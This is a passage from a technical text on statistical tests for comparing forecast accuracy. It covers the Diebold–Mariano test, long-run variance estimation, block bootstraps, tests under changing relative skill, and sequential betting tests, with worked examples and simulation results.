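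In other records the sum turns negative, so there is no standard error. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often this happens. With a horizon of six steps, the variance estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. When they copied the set-up of a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 quarterly forecasts made twelve quarters ahead, it was negative about a third of the time. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test always finds a difference. In the worst cases, this gave a test at the 10% level a false-positive rate of almost 50%.

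The Bartlett weights, which the Newey–West method uses, prevent negative estimates. They decline in a straight line from 1 at lag 0 to zero at lag $M$, which is called the bandwidth:

$$\hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{M}\right)\hat\gamma_j$$

The same number can be calculated from a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Take every stretch of $M$ consecutive deviations from the average, including the incomplete stretches at either end of the record. Add up the deviations in each stretch, square each sum, total the squares and divide by $MT$. In the example with $M = 3$ there are 14 stretches, and their squared sums total 112, so $\hat V = 112/36 = 3.11$. When deviations of the same sign come in runs, the sums are large. The statistic is now 1.96, almost exactly on the 5% threshold. The same record is therefore significant, not significant or borderline at that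 level, depending on how the evaluator weights two autocovariances.

The evaluator also has to choose the bandwidth. A small one leaves out long-lasting dependence and shrinks the autocovariances it does include. A large one adds many noisy autocovariances, so $\hat V$ varies more from one record to the next. Suppose the loss differential is an AR(1) series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, so its true long-run variance is three times its ordinary variance. Even if the evaluator knew the autocovariances exactly, a bandwidth of 4 would capture only 69% of the long-run variance, and a bandwidth of 13 would capture 90%. Two common rules give these bandwidths for 100 forecasts. The older rule, from Newey and West, is $4(T/100)^{2/9}$ rounded up. The newer rule, from Lazarus, Lewis, Stock and Watson, is $1.3\sqrt{T}$ rounded up. It is designed to balance false positives against missed differences,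 whereas the usual aim is to estimate the variance as accurately as possible.

### Thresholds that allow for a noisy variance

The threshold of 1.96 treats $\hat V$ as if it were the true long-run variance. That would be reasonable if the bandwidth were a tiny fraction of a very long record. Fixed-smoothing theory assumes instead that the bandwidth stays a fixed fraction $b = M/T$ of the record however long it gets, so the error in $\hat V$ never disappears and the statistic has a wider distribution. For Bartlett weights, Kiefer and Vogelsang approximate the two-sided 5% threshold as

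$$1.96 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3$$

With 100 forecasts, the threshold is 2.08 for a bandwidth of 4 and 2.35 for a bandwidth of 13. If the bandwidth equals the length of the record, the threshold is 4.81. In the example with 12 quarters and $M = 3$, it rises from 1.96 to 2.72, so the borderline result is no longer close to significant.

Some tests estimate the variance without using autocovariances directly. The periodogram method measures how strongly the loss differential moves in slow waves that complete 1 to $m$ cycles over the record. Each wave has a sine part and a cosine part, so the threshold comes from the t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. It is 4.30 with $m = 1$ and 2.45 with $m = 3$. Another method splits the record into blocks and treats the block averages as independent observations. In the example, four blocks of three quarters have averages of 2.67,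 1, −0.67 and 1. An ordinary t-test on these averages gives a statistic of 1.47, below the threshold of 3.18.

Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a software package that collects these tests, applied them to forecasts of US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They compared the survey's forecast for the current quarter with "no change" over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016:

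| Method | Statistic | 5% threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano, no autocovariances | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| With the small-sample correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Bartlett weights, short bandwidth | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Bartlett weights, bandwidth 9, fixed smoothing | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Four cosine waves | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Periodogram, $m = 3$ | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
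| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

The original rule includes no autocovariances here because the forecast horizons don't overlap. The two Bartlett tests have almost the same statistic but different thresholds. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results when the methods disagree, because the older tests produced too many false positives in short records in their simulations. They also suggest running the test at many bandwidths. Here, the difference is significant under the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test only at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3.

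The survey's lead over "no change" is clearer in a longer record. Shin and Schor replicated an earlier study by Tom Stark that covers about 90 quarters from 1985 to 2007. The survey's typical error was 68% to 78% as large as that of "no change" at horizons from the current quarter to four quarters ahead, and all five differences were significant at the 5% level. The survey was also compared with a stronger reference, an autoregression that forecasts growth from its own past. The survey's error was 19% smaller than the autoregression's for the current quarter. At longer horizons it was at most 8% smaller, and the differences were not close to significant even at the lenient threshold of 1.96.

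Harvey and colleagues compared several methods in simulations of short records. For forecasts one step ahead, the 1997 correction worked best. It had about the right false-positive rate and was up to 35 percentage points more likely than the periodogram test to detect a real difference. For longer horizons, they recommend the periodogram test. With more than eight forecasts, its false-positive rate stayed below 12% in a test at the 10% level. The rate for a Bartlett estimate with the ordinary t threshold reached almost 50% in the worst cases.

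### Intervals for skill scores

The Diebold–Mariano test shows whether two forecasters differ but not by how much, which is what a confidence interval for the skill score adds. The score is a ratio of two averages, so its standard error has no simple formula, and Pohle and colleagues estimate it with a moving block bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap creates artificial records by drawing single forecasts at random from the real one, which destroys the dependence between neighbours. The block version draws whole stretches. For a record of $N$ forecasts and a block length of $l$, it works like this:

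1. List every stretch of $l$ consecutive dates, overlapping ones included. There are $N-l+1$ of them.
2. Draw stretches at random, with replacement, and join them until the artificial record has $N$ dates. Keep the losses of all forecasters, variables and horizons on a date together.
3. Calculate the skill score of the artificial record.
4. Repeat many times. The standard deviation of the artificial skill scores is the standard error of the real one.

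Pohle and colleagues recommend a block length of about three times $N^{1/4}$, with $N^{1/4}$ rounded down. For 116 quarters the block length is 9, so each artificial record consists of 13 blocks drawn from 108 possible blocks, with the last date dropped. Longer blocks preserve longer-lasting dependence but leave fewer separate stretches to draw from.

For a simple average, the variance from this bootstrap is nearly the same as the Bartlett estimate with a bandwidth equal to the block length. It is therefore also too small when dependence is strong and the record is short. Pohle and colleagues measured the effect by simulating losses with an autocorrelation of 0.6 and counting how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true skill scores. When there were 24 scores, the intervals had to contain all of them at once:

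| Method | 100 dates, 1 score | 100 dates, 24 scores | 400 dates, 1 score | 400 dates, 24 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap, separate intervals | 57% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Block bootstrap, separate intervals | 78% | 9% | 86% | 16% |
| Block bootstrap, simultaneous band | 78% | 62% | 86% | 81% |

Extra data doesn't help the ordinary bootstrap at all, while the block bootstrap improves but still falls short of 90%.

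Simultaneous bands address a separate problem, that evaluators usually look at many skill scores. If eight horizons each have a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight intervals contain their true values is 43%. A Bonferroni band divides the permitted 10% chance of error among the eight horizons. Each interval then extends 2.5 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.64, so it is about 50% wider. Narrower bands are possible when the scores are correlated, but Pohle and colleagues prefer the Bonferroni band for time series because its extra width partly offsets the underestimated variance.

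They applied it to their comparison of the drifting and fixed economic models, which covers 116 quarters from 1991 to 2019. Dependence over time had already roughly doubled the width of the intervals, and covering all eight horizons at once widened them considerably more. For forecasts of full probability distributions one quarter ahead, the skill score was about 15%, with a 90% band from 5.6% to 23.8%. The improvement remained significant up to three quarters ahead. For single-value forecasts one quarter ahead, the score was 13.4%, with a band from 0.3% to 26.5%. Averaged over all horizons and variables, the skill score for single-value forecasts was 1.8%, with an interval from −14.4% to 18%. A test would show only that this difference is not significant, while the interval also shows that the data are compatible with a large gain or a large loss.

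Their other case compares 2022 weather forecasts for Europe from the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with those from Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model. Pangu-Weather produces single forecasts, which were converted into probabilities using a statistical method called EasyUQ. Its temperature forecasts were significantly better than the ensemble's up to about 100 hours ahead and significantly worse beyond about 150 hours. In between, the band included zero. When Pohle and colleagues instead obtained probabilities by adding random noise to Pangu's starting conditions, its forecasts were competitive with the ensemble's only for the first 24 hours.

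These forecasts cover 35,200 grid points, but all come from the same year of weather. Blocks of 12 days account for weather patterns that last a week or so, but they can't be used to estimate how much the results would change in a different winter. Pohle and colleagues also mapped the skill score at every grid point, and they describe these maps as exploratory because there are far more points than dates.

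### Loss differentials that barely settle

All these methods assume that dependence fades quickly compared with the length of the record. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, examined what happens when it doesn't. They simulated a target that depends on a persistent predictor $x$:

$$y_t = \alpha + x_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

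where $u_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are independent noise. One forecaster uses the predictor but leaves out the constant $\alpha$, so the error is $\alpha + u_t$. The other always forecasts the long-run average $\alpha$, so the error is $x_{t-1} + u_t$. If $\alpha^2$ equals the variance of $x$, the two have the same expected squared error, and any significant difference is a false positive. The loss differential is

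$$d_t = \left(\alpha^2 - x_{t-1}^2\right) + 2u_t\left(\alpha - x_{t-1}\right)$$

Only the $x_{t-1}^2$ part of the loss differential carries over from one date to the next. Its persistence is about $\phi^2$, or 0.81 when $\phi = 0.9$, as in Jarman and Smith's example. The term with $u_t$ adds new noise at each date, which makes the dependence look milder than it is. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the loss differential is only about 0.46, but it then falls by just 19% with each further lag. Treating the loss differential as an AR(1) series with an autocorrelation of 0.46 would count 50 forecasts as about 18 independent ones, when the correct number is about 9.

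Coroneo and Iacone ran 10,000 simulations for each level of persistence, with 50 forecasts and a nominal 5% test. They used fixed-smoothing thresholds throughout. The false-positive rates were:

| Persistence of the predictor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, bandwidth 2 | 6% | 7% | 18% | 35% | 56% | 83% |
| Bartlett, bandwidth 7 | 5% | 6% | 12% | 23% | 38% | 71% |
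| Bartlett, bandwidth 50 | 5% | 6% | 10% | 18% | 28% | 55% |
| Periodogram, $m = 1$ | 5% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 18% | 42% |

The periodogram with a single wave does best, but at a persistence of 0.99 it still finds a false difference in 42% of records. Doubling the length of each record to 100 forecasts lowers this rate to 32%.

The failure is easiest to understand when the loss differential is a random walk that starts at zero and has a step variance of $\sigma^2$. Its average over $T$ dates typically lies about $\sigma\sqrt{T/3}$ from zero. Its sample variance is about $T\sigma^2/6$, and the first few autocovariances are almost as large because neighbouring values are nearly equal. The Bartlett weights on both sides of lag 0 add up to $M$, so $\hat V$ is about $MT\sigma^2/6$. The typical size of the test statistic is then

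$$\frac{\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{T/3}}{\sqrt{MT/6}} = \sqrt{\frac{2T}{M}}$$

With the Newey–West bandwidth, this is about 7 for 100 forecasts and nearly 12 for 400, while the threshold stays at 1.96, so more data makes a false positive more likely. If the bandwidth grows in proportion to the record, the statistic stops growing, but it still exceeds the threshold too often. With a bandwidth of a tenth of the record, its typical size is about 4.5, compared with a fixed-smoothing threshold of 2.26. A real difference in average loss has little effect in either case, because the random walk's average eventually becomes much larger than any fixed difference. In the simulations at a persistence of 0.99, the test with a bandwidth of 2 found a difference 83% of the time whether or not one existed.

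A series with persistence just below 1 has a long-run average, but in a short record it behaves much like a random walk. The effect depends on the persistence relative to the length of the record, so a persistence of 0.95 may be harmless with thousands of forecasts but make the test very unreliable with 50.

At lower persistence, the bigger problem is failing to detect a real difference between forecasters. Coroneo and Iacone also simulated cases in which the forecaster who uses the predictor has an expected squared error 1.0 lower than the other. With 50 forecasts and a bandwidth of 2, the test detected this difference 88% of the time when the predictor had no persistence, 58% at a persistence of 0.5 and 21% at 0.8, where the false-positive rate was already 18%. Detection falls mainly because the true standard error of the average loss differential rises from about 0.35 to about 1.3. The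 comparison is slightly unfair to the test because the losses also grow with persistence, so a gap of 1.0 corresponds to a skill score of 0.50 with no persistence and 0.26 at 0.8. Using the periodogram with one wave, which gave the fewest false positives, the test detected the difference 36% of the time with no persistence and 5% at 0.8.

Coroneo and Iacone found both problems in forecasts of euro-area inflation. They compared an AR(1) model, re-estimated every quarter on the previous ten years, with a constant forecast of 2%, the inflation target. For the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020, the average squared errors were:

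| Horizon in quarters | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) model | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Constant 2% | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

The model's skill score against the constant is 0.90 at one quarter ahead and 0.75 at two. But the periodogram test with one or two waves, which produces the fewest false positives, showed no difference significant at the 5% level at any horizon. Two tests more prone to false positives, the periodogram with three waves and the Bartlett estimate with a bandwidth equal to the whole record, showed a significant difference only at one quarter ahead. The Bartlett test with a bandwidth of 2 showed significant differences up to five quarters ahead, but Coroneo and Iacone discard that result because such tests produce so many false positives.

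The dependence comes from the reference forecast, a constant 2%. At one quarter ahead, the model's squared errors have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.09, while the constant's squared errors and the loss differential both have one of 0.86. Inflation was below 2% for long stretches of the decade, and the constant was too high throughout each of them. Diebold's argument that wandering components cancel doesn't help here, because a constant forecast does not follow inflation, so its errors wander while the model's do not. Coroneo and Iacone point out that, perversely, it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor one than that it beats one nearly as good. They attribute this to the test's lack of power. The test's caution is also partly justified, since the constant's average loss depends on how often and how far inflation strays from 2%, and 44 quarters include only a few such episodes.

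A reference forecast that follows the series, such as "no change", would avoid much of this problem at short horizons. Coroneo and Iacone suggest testing the loss differential for a random walk before trusting a Diebold–Mariano result. In their own tests, they couldn't rule out a random walk at most horizons, though such tests have little power with 44 observations. They also cite simulations by Khalaf and Saunders in which bootstrap versions of the Diebold–Mariano test also became unreliable when dependence was strong relative to the length of the record. Ulrich Müller devised a test that copes with strong persistence, but it needs longer records than most forecast comparisons have.

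### How large a lead must be

Even when dependence is moderate, a test needs a large lead or a long record. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of equally good forecasters and recorded how far apart their average squared errors were by chance. Each forecaster's errors followed an AR(1) series and were correlated with the other's. The table gives the reduction in average squared error that a forecaster would need for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test:

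| Autocorrelation of each forecaster's errors | Correlation between the two forecasters' errors | 40 forecasts | 80 forecasts | 160 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 67% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 45% | 37% | 29% |

Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction typically takes more than 100 forecasts to become significant, which is over 25 years of quarterly forecasts. Two forecasters who make similar mistakes are easier to tell apart, for the same reason that Geer's pairing worked. Ashley also tried error distributions with thinner and fatter tails than the normal distribution, and the thresholds changed little when the two forecasters' errors were highly correlated.

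Kunst objects to using such tests to choose between forecasting models. Someone who needs a forecast has to pick a model, and a test that finds no significant difference doesn't help. The null hypothesis is also implausible, since two different models will hardly ever have exactly the same expected loss. In simulations with ten forecasts per record, Kunst compared two simple models of a series that was a mixture of both, and estimated that a researcher would be unable to decide between them in about 90% of cases. But the simulations also suggested that the test's bias towards the simpler model sometimes helps find the model that forecasts best.

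The objection applies to choosing a forecast for next quarter, where the model with the lower average loss is a reasonable pick even if its lead is not statistically significant, provided that switching takes little money or effort. The objection is weaker when someone presents a past record as proof of skill, because the audience then needs to know how large a lead chance could have produced.

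## Testing when relative skill changes over time

When relative skill changes over time, judging a past record and choosing a forecaster for next month are separate problems. Suppose A and B forecast inflation every month for ten years. Let the loss differential be B's loss minus A's, so that positive values favour A. Its expected value is +0.5 in the first five years and −0.5 in the last five, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. The two forecasters are equally good on average over the whole record, but not in any single month. An evaluator who scores only the first 80 months will typically find A ahead by 0.25, or about two standard errors, while one who scores only the last 80 will typically find B ahead by the same margin.

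Smetanina (2019), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, found this pattern in forecasts of the daily variance of IBM's share returns between 2006 and 2016. The forecasts came from two versions of a standard volatility model that differ only in how common they assume extreme returns to be. Depending on when scoring began, a Diebold–Mariano-type test significantly favoured one model, significantly favoured the other, or showed no significant difference, so a researcher who reports a single starting date could obtain any of these results.

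"Equal skill" can therefore mean several things, and Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, set the hypotheses of the main tests side by side. They differ in what they assume about the expected loss differential:

| Test | Hypothesis about the expected loss differential | True of A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | It never changes, and it is zero | No, because it changes |
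| Giacomini–Rossi | Zero at every date | No |
| Giacomini–White, conditional version | Zero at every date, given everything known when the forecasts were made | No |
| Harvey and colleagues | Free to change, but zero on average over the record | Yes |

### Equal on average over the record

Harvey and colleagues, like Diebold and Mariano, test which forecaster had the lower average loss, and their hypothesis applies only to the period scored. Two forecasters with the same average loss from 1990 to 2010 may have different average losses from 1990 to 2015.

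The standard test copes badly with a changing lead because it measures every loss differential from the average of the whole record. For A and B that average is near zero, so the differentials are mostly positive for five years and mostly negative for the next five. The estimated long-run variance treats this as strong autocorrelation. With Bartlett weights and bandwidth $M$, it becomes approximately

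$$\hat V \approx V + M\,V_\mu$$

where $V$ is the true long-run variance of the noise and $V_\mu$ is the variance of the expected differential around its average. For A and B, $V = 1$ and $V_\mu = 0.25$. The Newey–West rule gives a bandwidth of 5 for 120 months, so $\hat V$ is about 2.25 and the standard error is 1.5 times too large. A nominal 5% test then has a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. If A had a real average lead of 0.2, the statistic would typically be 1.5 instead of 2.2, and the test would usually miss it. Because the bandwidth grows with the record, longer records make the exaggeration worse, and the false-positive rate tends to zero.

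Harvey and colleagues simulated loss differentials whose expected value moves from $-a$ to $+a$ around the middle of the record, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The false-positive rates at a nominal 5% were:

| Size of the swing, $a$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, 75 forecasts | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
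| Standard test, 150 forecasts | 5.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Standard test, 300 forecasts | 5.0% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Modified test, 150 forecasts | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Their modified test has the same numerator as the standard test, the average loss differential, but it estimates the variance after subtracting a local average from each differential. The local average gives most weight to neighbours in time, so with 150 forecasts it mostly covers the ten or so on either side. In the simulations, the modified test detected real average leads equally often however much the lead swung, while the standard test detected fewer as the swing grew. When the lead never changed, the two tests performed almost identically.

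The choice between the two tests can affect the conclusion in practice. Harvey and colleagues compared two models of UK house-price growth over 132 quarters from 1991 to 2023. One model used past price growth and the other used changes in the ratio of rents to prices. For absolute errors one quarter ahead, the standard test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.21 in favour of past price growth, and the modified test gave 0.04. Five quarters ahead, the rent model did better, with p-values of 0.12 from the standard test and 0.05 from the modified test. In 152 quarters of US output forecasts, where relative skill varied less, the two tests nearly always agreed.

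The modified test can mistake persistent noise for a drifting mean. Subtracting the local average also removes any dependence that lasts much longer than the local window, so the variance estimate is too small. Even moderate dependence had some effect in simulations by Harvey and colleagues. With 75 forecasts and the strongest autocorrelation they tried, the false-positive rate was 8.8%, compared with 6.7% for the standard test. Loss differentials are far more persistent in Coroneo and Iacone's comparison of an inflation model with a constant 2% forecast. The modified test would treat each long spell of low inflation in those data as a fixed feature of the decade, not as a chance event. That is reasonable for judging which forecast did better in that decade, but the result is a poor guide to the next one.

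### Searching for the period when one forecaster led

The fluctuation test, which Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published in 2010, looks for any stretch in which one forecaster was ahead. Its hypothesis is that the two are equally good at every date. The evaluator slides a window of $m$ forecasts along the record and calculates for each position

$$F = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window}} d_t$$

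where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance estimated from the whole record. The largest absolute value of $F$ is the test statistic. Its threshold has to allow for the search over many windows, so it exceeds 1.96. At the 5% level it is about 2.8 if the window covers half the record and about 3.4 if it covers a tenth.

For A and B, a 60-month window over the first half has an average of 0.5. Dividing by the true standard error gives $0.5\sqrt{60} = 3.9$, well above 2.8. But $\hat\sigma$ comes from the whole record, and the change in the lead inflates it by 1.5, so the typical statistic is only 2.6. The change that the evaluator is looking for thus partly hides itself. (The noise in the other windows gives a few more chances of crossing the threshold.)

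The evaluator must also choose the window length. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, note that in Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, windows of a tenth of the record produced too many false positives in short records, while longer windows were less likely to detect a temporary lead. Smetanina objects that using only local data probably makes the test weak, and that it shows who was better at some point in the past, which rarely helps in choosing a forecaster for the future. One exception is a single lasting reversal, for which Giacomini and Rossi have a separate test that searches for one date after which the candidate forecaster does better. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) replaces both tests with a one-sided scan over months and horizons, designed to have the right false-positive rate in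 small samples.

A very brief and very large lead can defeat both the Diebold–Mariano and the fluctuation test. Suppose that one of $T$ loss differentials has an enormous value $D$ and the rest are negligible. The average is $D/T$ and the standard deviation is about $D/\sqrt{T}$, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}\cdot D/T}{D/\sqrt{T}} = 1$$

however large $D$ is. Iacone and colleagues proved that the statistic converges to 1 in absolute value, so the test loses all its power. The same calculation for a fluctuation window that contains the shock gives $\sqrt{T/m}$. That is 1.4 for a window of half the record and 3.2 for a tenth, in both cases below the threshold.

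The Covid-19 recession was a shock of this kind. Iacone and colleagues compared estimates of current-quarter US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a naive forecast. Both tests favoured the survey when the pandemic quarters were left out, but neither did when they were included. They recommend leaving such quarters out of the main comparison and examining them separately. If the date of the shock is known, the evaluator can check whether that quarter's loss differential is further from the average than 95% of the others. Excluding quarters is sound for a pandemic that everyone can date, but evaluators who choose exclusions after seeing the scores can remove whatever hurts their preferred forecaster. Exclusion also leaves crises out of the main comparison, although forecast errors do the most harm then.

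*A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) keeps the rolling windows and the hypothesis of equality at every date, but makes the window's share of the record shrink toward zero as the record grows. Its rule of thumb for the window length is $0.3\,T^{0.65}$, which gives windows of 41 forecasts for a record of 2,000 and 6 for a record of 120. A record then contains many separate windows, and the largest average behaves like the largest of many normal draws. After rescaling, the chance that the statistic stays below $x$ is $\exp(-2e^{-x})$, so the 5% threshold is 3.66 and needs no simulation.

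Short windows are better at detecting brief leads. In a simulation with 2,000 dates, one forecaster gained a lead and lost it to the other within 41 dates. Fluctuation windows covering 5% to 20% of the record averaged the two phases together and had little power, while the short windows detected them much more often.

Short windows have another benefit when forecasters fit models to past data. Their estimation errors affect many successive losses and can distort the Diebold–Mariano test. The usual correction requires knowing the model and how the forecaster fitted it, which companies rarely disclose. Within a short window, these errors have a negligible effect compared with the noise. Demetrescu and colleagues applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the survey typically beat autoregressions and "no change" forecasts mainly in recessions, and did about as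 well as them in calmer times.

The method has low sensitivity to a small, steady lead. With 2,000 independent loss differentials that have a standard deviation of 1, the Diebold–Mariano test needs an average of 0.044 for significance, while this method needs an average of about 0.6 in at least one window of 41. The method also assumes that dependence fades quickly and that the windows are long enough for their averages to be roughly normal. The second assumption is doubtful with six forecasts. The basic version requires stable volatility, and Demetrescu and colleagues provide a variant for changing volatility.

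### Predicting who will be ahead

Anyone choosing between two forecasters would like to know whether something observable today indicates who will do better next time. Giacomini and Halbert White addressed this in 2006 with a test of conditional predictive ability. Its hypothesis is

$$E(d_{t+h} \mid \text{information at time } t) = 0$$

at every date. If it holds, nothing known at time $t$ can predict the loss differential. The evaluator picks some variables $z_t$ that might predict it, usually a constant and the latest loss differential, and multiplies them by the differential $h$ steps later. Under the hypothesis the products average zero. With $n$ products and their average $\bar g$, the statistic is

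$$W = n\,\bar g'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar g, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t\, d_{t+h}$$

where $\hat\Omega$ is the estimated long-run variance of the products. With two variables, $W$ must exceed 5.99 for significance at the 5% level. At a horizon of one step, the products are uncorrelated under the hypothesis, so $\hat\Omega$ needs no autocovariances.

If the differential is +1 for 20 months and then −1 for 20, its average is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is also zero. But 38 of the 39 products of neighbouring differentials are +1 and one is −1, which makes $W$ about 35. The differentials for A and B are noisy, so the correlation between neighbours is only 0.2, and the $W$ test would detect the change about half the time with 120 months of data.

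McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, objects that the hypothesis is almost never true. For squared errors, the loss differential between forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ is

$$(y-f_1)^2-(y-f_2)^2 = (f_1-f_2)(f_1+f_2-2y)$$

The expected difference between two forecasts' squared errors is zero only if the forecasts are identical or the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. McCracken uses the example of inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan. If one forecasts 2% and the other 3%, equal conditional skill requires expected inflation to be 2.5%, and it must equal the midpoint of their forecasts every month. For Goldman Sachs's forecasts to also have the same conditional skill as Morgan Stanley's, they must always match J.P. Morgan's. McCracken did construct a case in which the hypothesis of equal conditional skill holds, but only by designing a series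 around one particular forecasting method.

The test does not reliably reject the hypothesis when it is false. McCracken simulated several departures from the hypothesis, and a simple version of the test usually detected them less than 25% of the time in records of 25 to 175 forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, the detection rate ranged from about 10% to 80%. The version that uses the latest differential was no better overall, although it did much better in some cases where the forecast horizon didn't match the one built into the series. At a horizon of twelve steps, that version's false-positive rate reached 40% in small samples.

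A non-significant result therefore provides almost no information, and a significant one rejects a hypothesis that few people believed. The test is more useful for finding variables that predict the loss differential. If the latest loss differential predicts the next one, a user can switch forecasters or change the weights when combining them, then check on later data whether this improves the forecasts.

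### Counting wins

DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, use a test that needs no variance estimate. Whenever forecaster A's forecast is closer to the outcome than B's, the evaluator takes one step up, and otherwise one step down. After $N$ forecasts with $K$ wins for A, the displacement is

$$K-(N-K) = 2K-N$$

Under the null hypothesis, every comparison is an independent toss of a fair coin. After $N$ comparisons the displacement has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, so it is significant at the 5% level if it lies beyond $\pm 1.96\sqrt{N}$.

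If A wins 21 of 30 comparisons, the displacement is 12 and the limit is 10.7, so A's lead is significant. The exact probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance is 4.3%. But if the wins come in blocks of three, perhaps because the target periods overlap, there are only 10 independent comparisons, of which A won 7. The displacement is then 4, below the limit of 6.2, and the probability rises to 34%.

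The test works with nearly any rule for picking a winner and assumes nothing about the distribution of errors, but it ignores the size of each win. If A wins 21 times by 0.1 and loses 9 times by 1, the test favours A even though A's average loss is higher.

DelSole and Tippett tried to correct for serial correlation by skipping months, removing fitted autocorrelation and adjusting the p-values. Errors in their seasonal forecasts remained correlated even after twelve months, and the conclusions depended on the method of correction. They applied the test anyway and interpreted a rejection as evidence against independent tosses of a fair coin. They argue that a rejection is useful even if serial correlation caused it, because if A was better yesterday and such leads persist, a user should lean towards A tomorrow. That is a fair argument for weighting the next forecast, but it doesn't show that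 A is better in the long run.

A plot of the walk also shows when one forecast gained its lead over another. DelSole and Tippett compared forecasts of tropical Pacific temperatures made 2.5 months ahead. One US model, CFSv2, fell significantly behind all the others within a few years of 1999. They had corrected each model's average error using data from before 1999, and new satellite data had introduced a jump in CFSv2's starting conditions in late 1998.

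The limit $1.96\sqrt{N}$ on the plot, however, is valid only for a length $N$ chosen in advance. A fair random walk will eventually cross it if it runs long enough, so an evaluator who watches the plot and stops at a crossing will always find a winner, even between two equally skillful forecasts.

### Testing by betting

Other tests can also produce too many false positives if the evaluator checks them repeatedly. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a 5% t-test on 600 independent forecasts. The false-positive rate was 12% when the evaluator also checked after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped if the result was significant. Their test allows continuous checking because it measures evidence as a gambler's winnings from betting against the null hypothesis.

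Suppose B gives rain a probability of 50% and A gives it 80%. The hypothesis is that B's forecast is at least as good as A's. Under the Brier score, this is true if the real probability of rain is at most 65%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. A gambler who doubts the hypothesis bets on rain at odds that are fair at 65%. If the gambler believes A's 80%, the best stake multiplies the capital by $0.80/0.65 = 1.23$ if it rains and by $0.20/0.35 = 0.57$ if it doesn't. In general, with midpoint $m_t$ and the gambler's own probability $r_t$, the multiplier is

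$$E_t = \frac{r_t}{m_t}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad E_t = \frac{1-r_t}{1-m_t}\ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

provided that $r_t$ lies on A's side of the midpoint. Statisticians call such a multiplier an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and reinvests everything, so after $T$ forecasts the capital is $E_1 \times E_2 \times \dots \times E_T$. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, by a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville. An evaluator can therefore check after every forecast and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20. If it actually rains on 80% of such days, the capital typically grows by about 5.6% per forecast and reaches 20 after about 55 forecasts.

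This betting test doesn't require stationarity or an estimate of the long-run variance. Each bet only has to be unfavourable given what was known when the gambler placed it, so the probability of rain may drift, jump or depend on past outcomes. Runs of rain don't produce false evidence either, because the hypothesis is about each forecast given everything that came before it.

The hypothesis is that B is at least as good as A at every date, so rejecting it shows only that A was better at some dates. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who is better by 0.1 every Sunday and worse by 1 on each of the other six days. A powerful test would reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, although the other one is clearly preferable. Henzi and Ziegel suggest using their test to compare a new method with an established one, where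 the new method should at least beat the old one in some situations.

Choe and Ramdas instead test whether one forecaster has been better on average up to each date. They give a confidence interval for the average lead that holds at all dates at once. In its simplest form, for loss differentials between −1 and 1, the interval at the 95% level is

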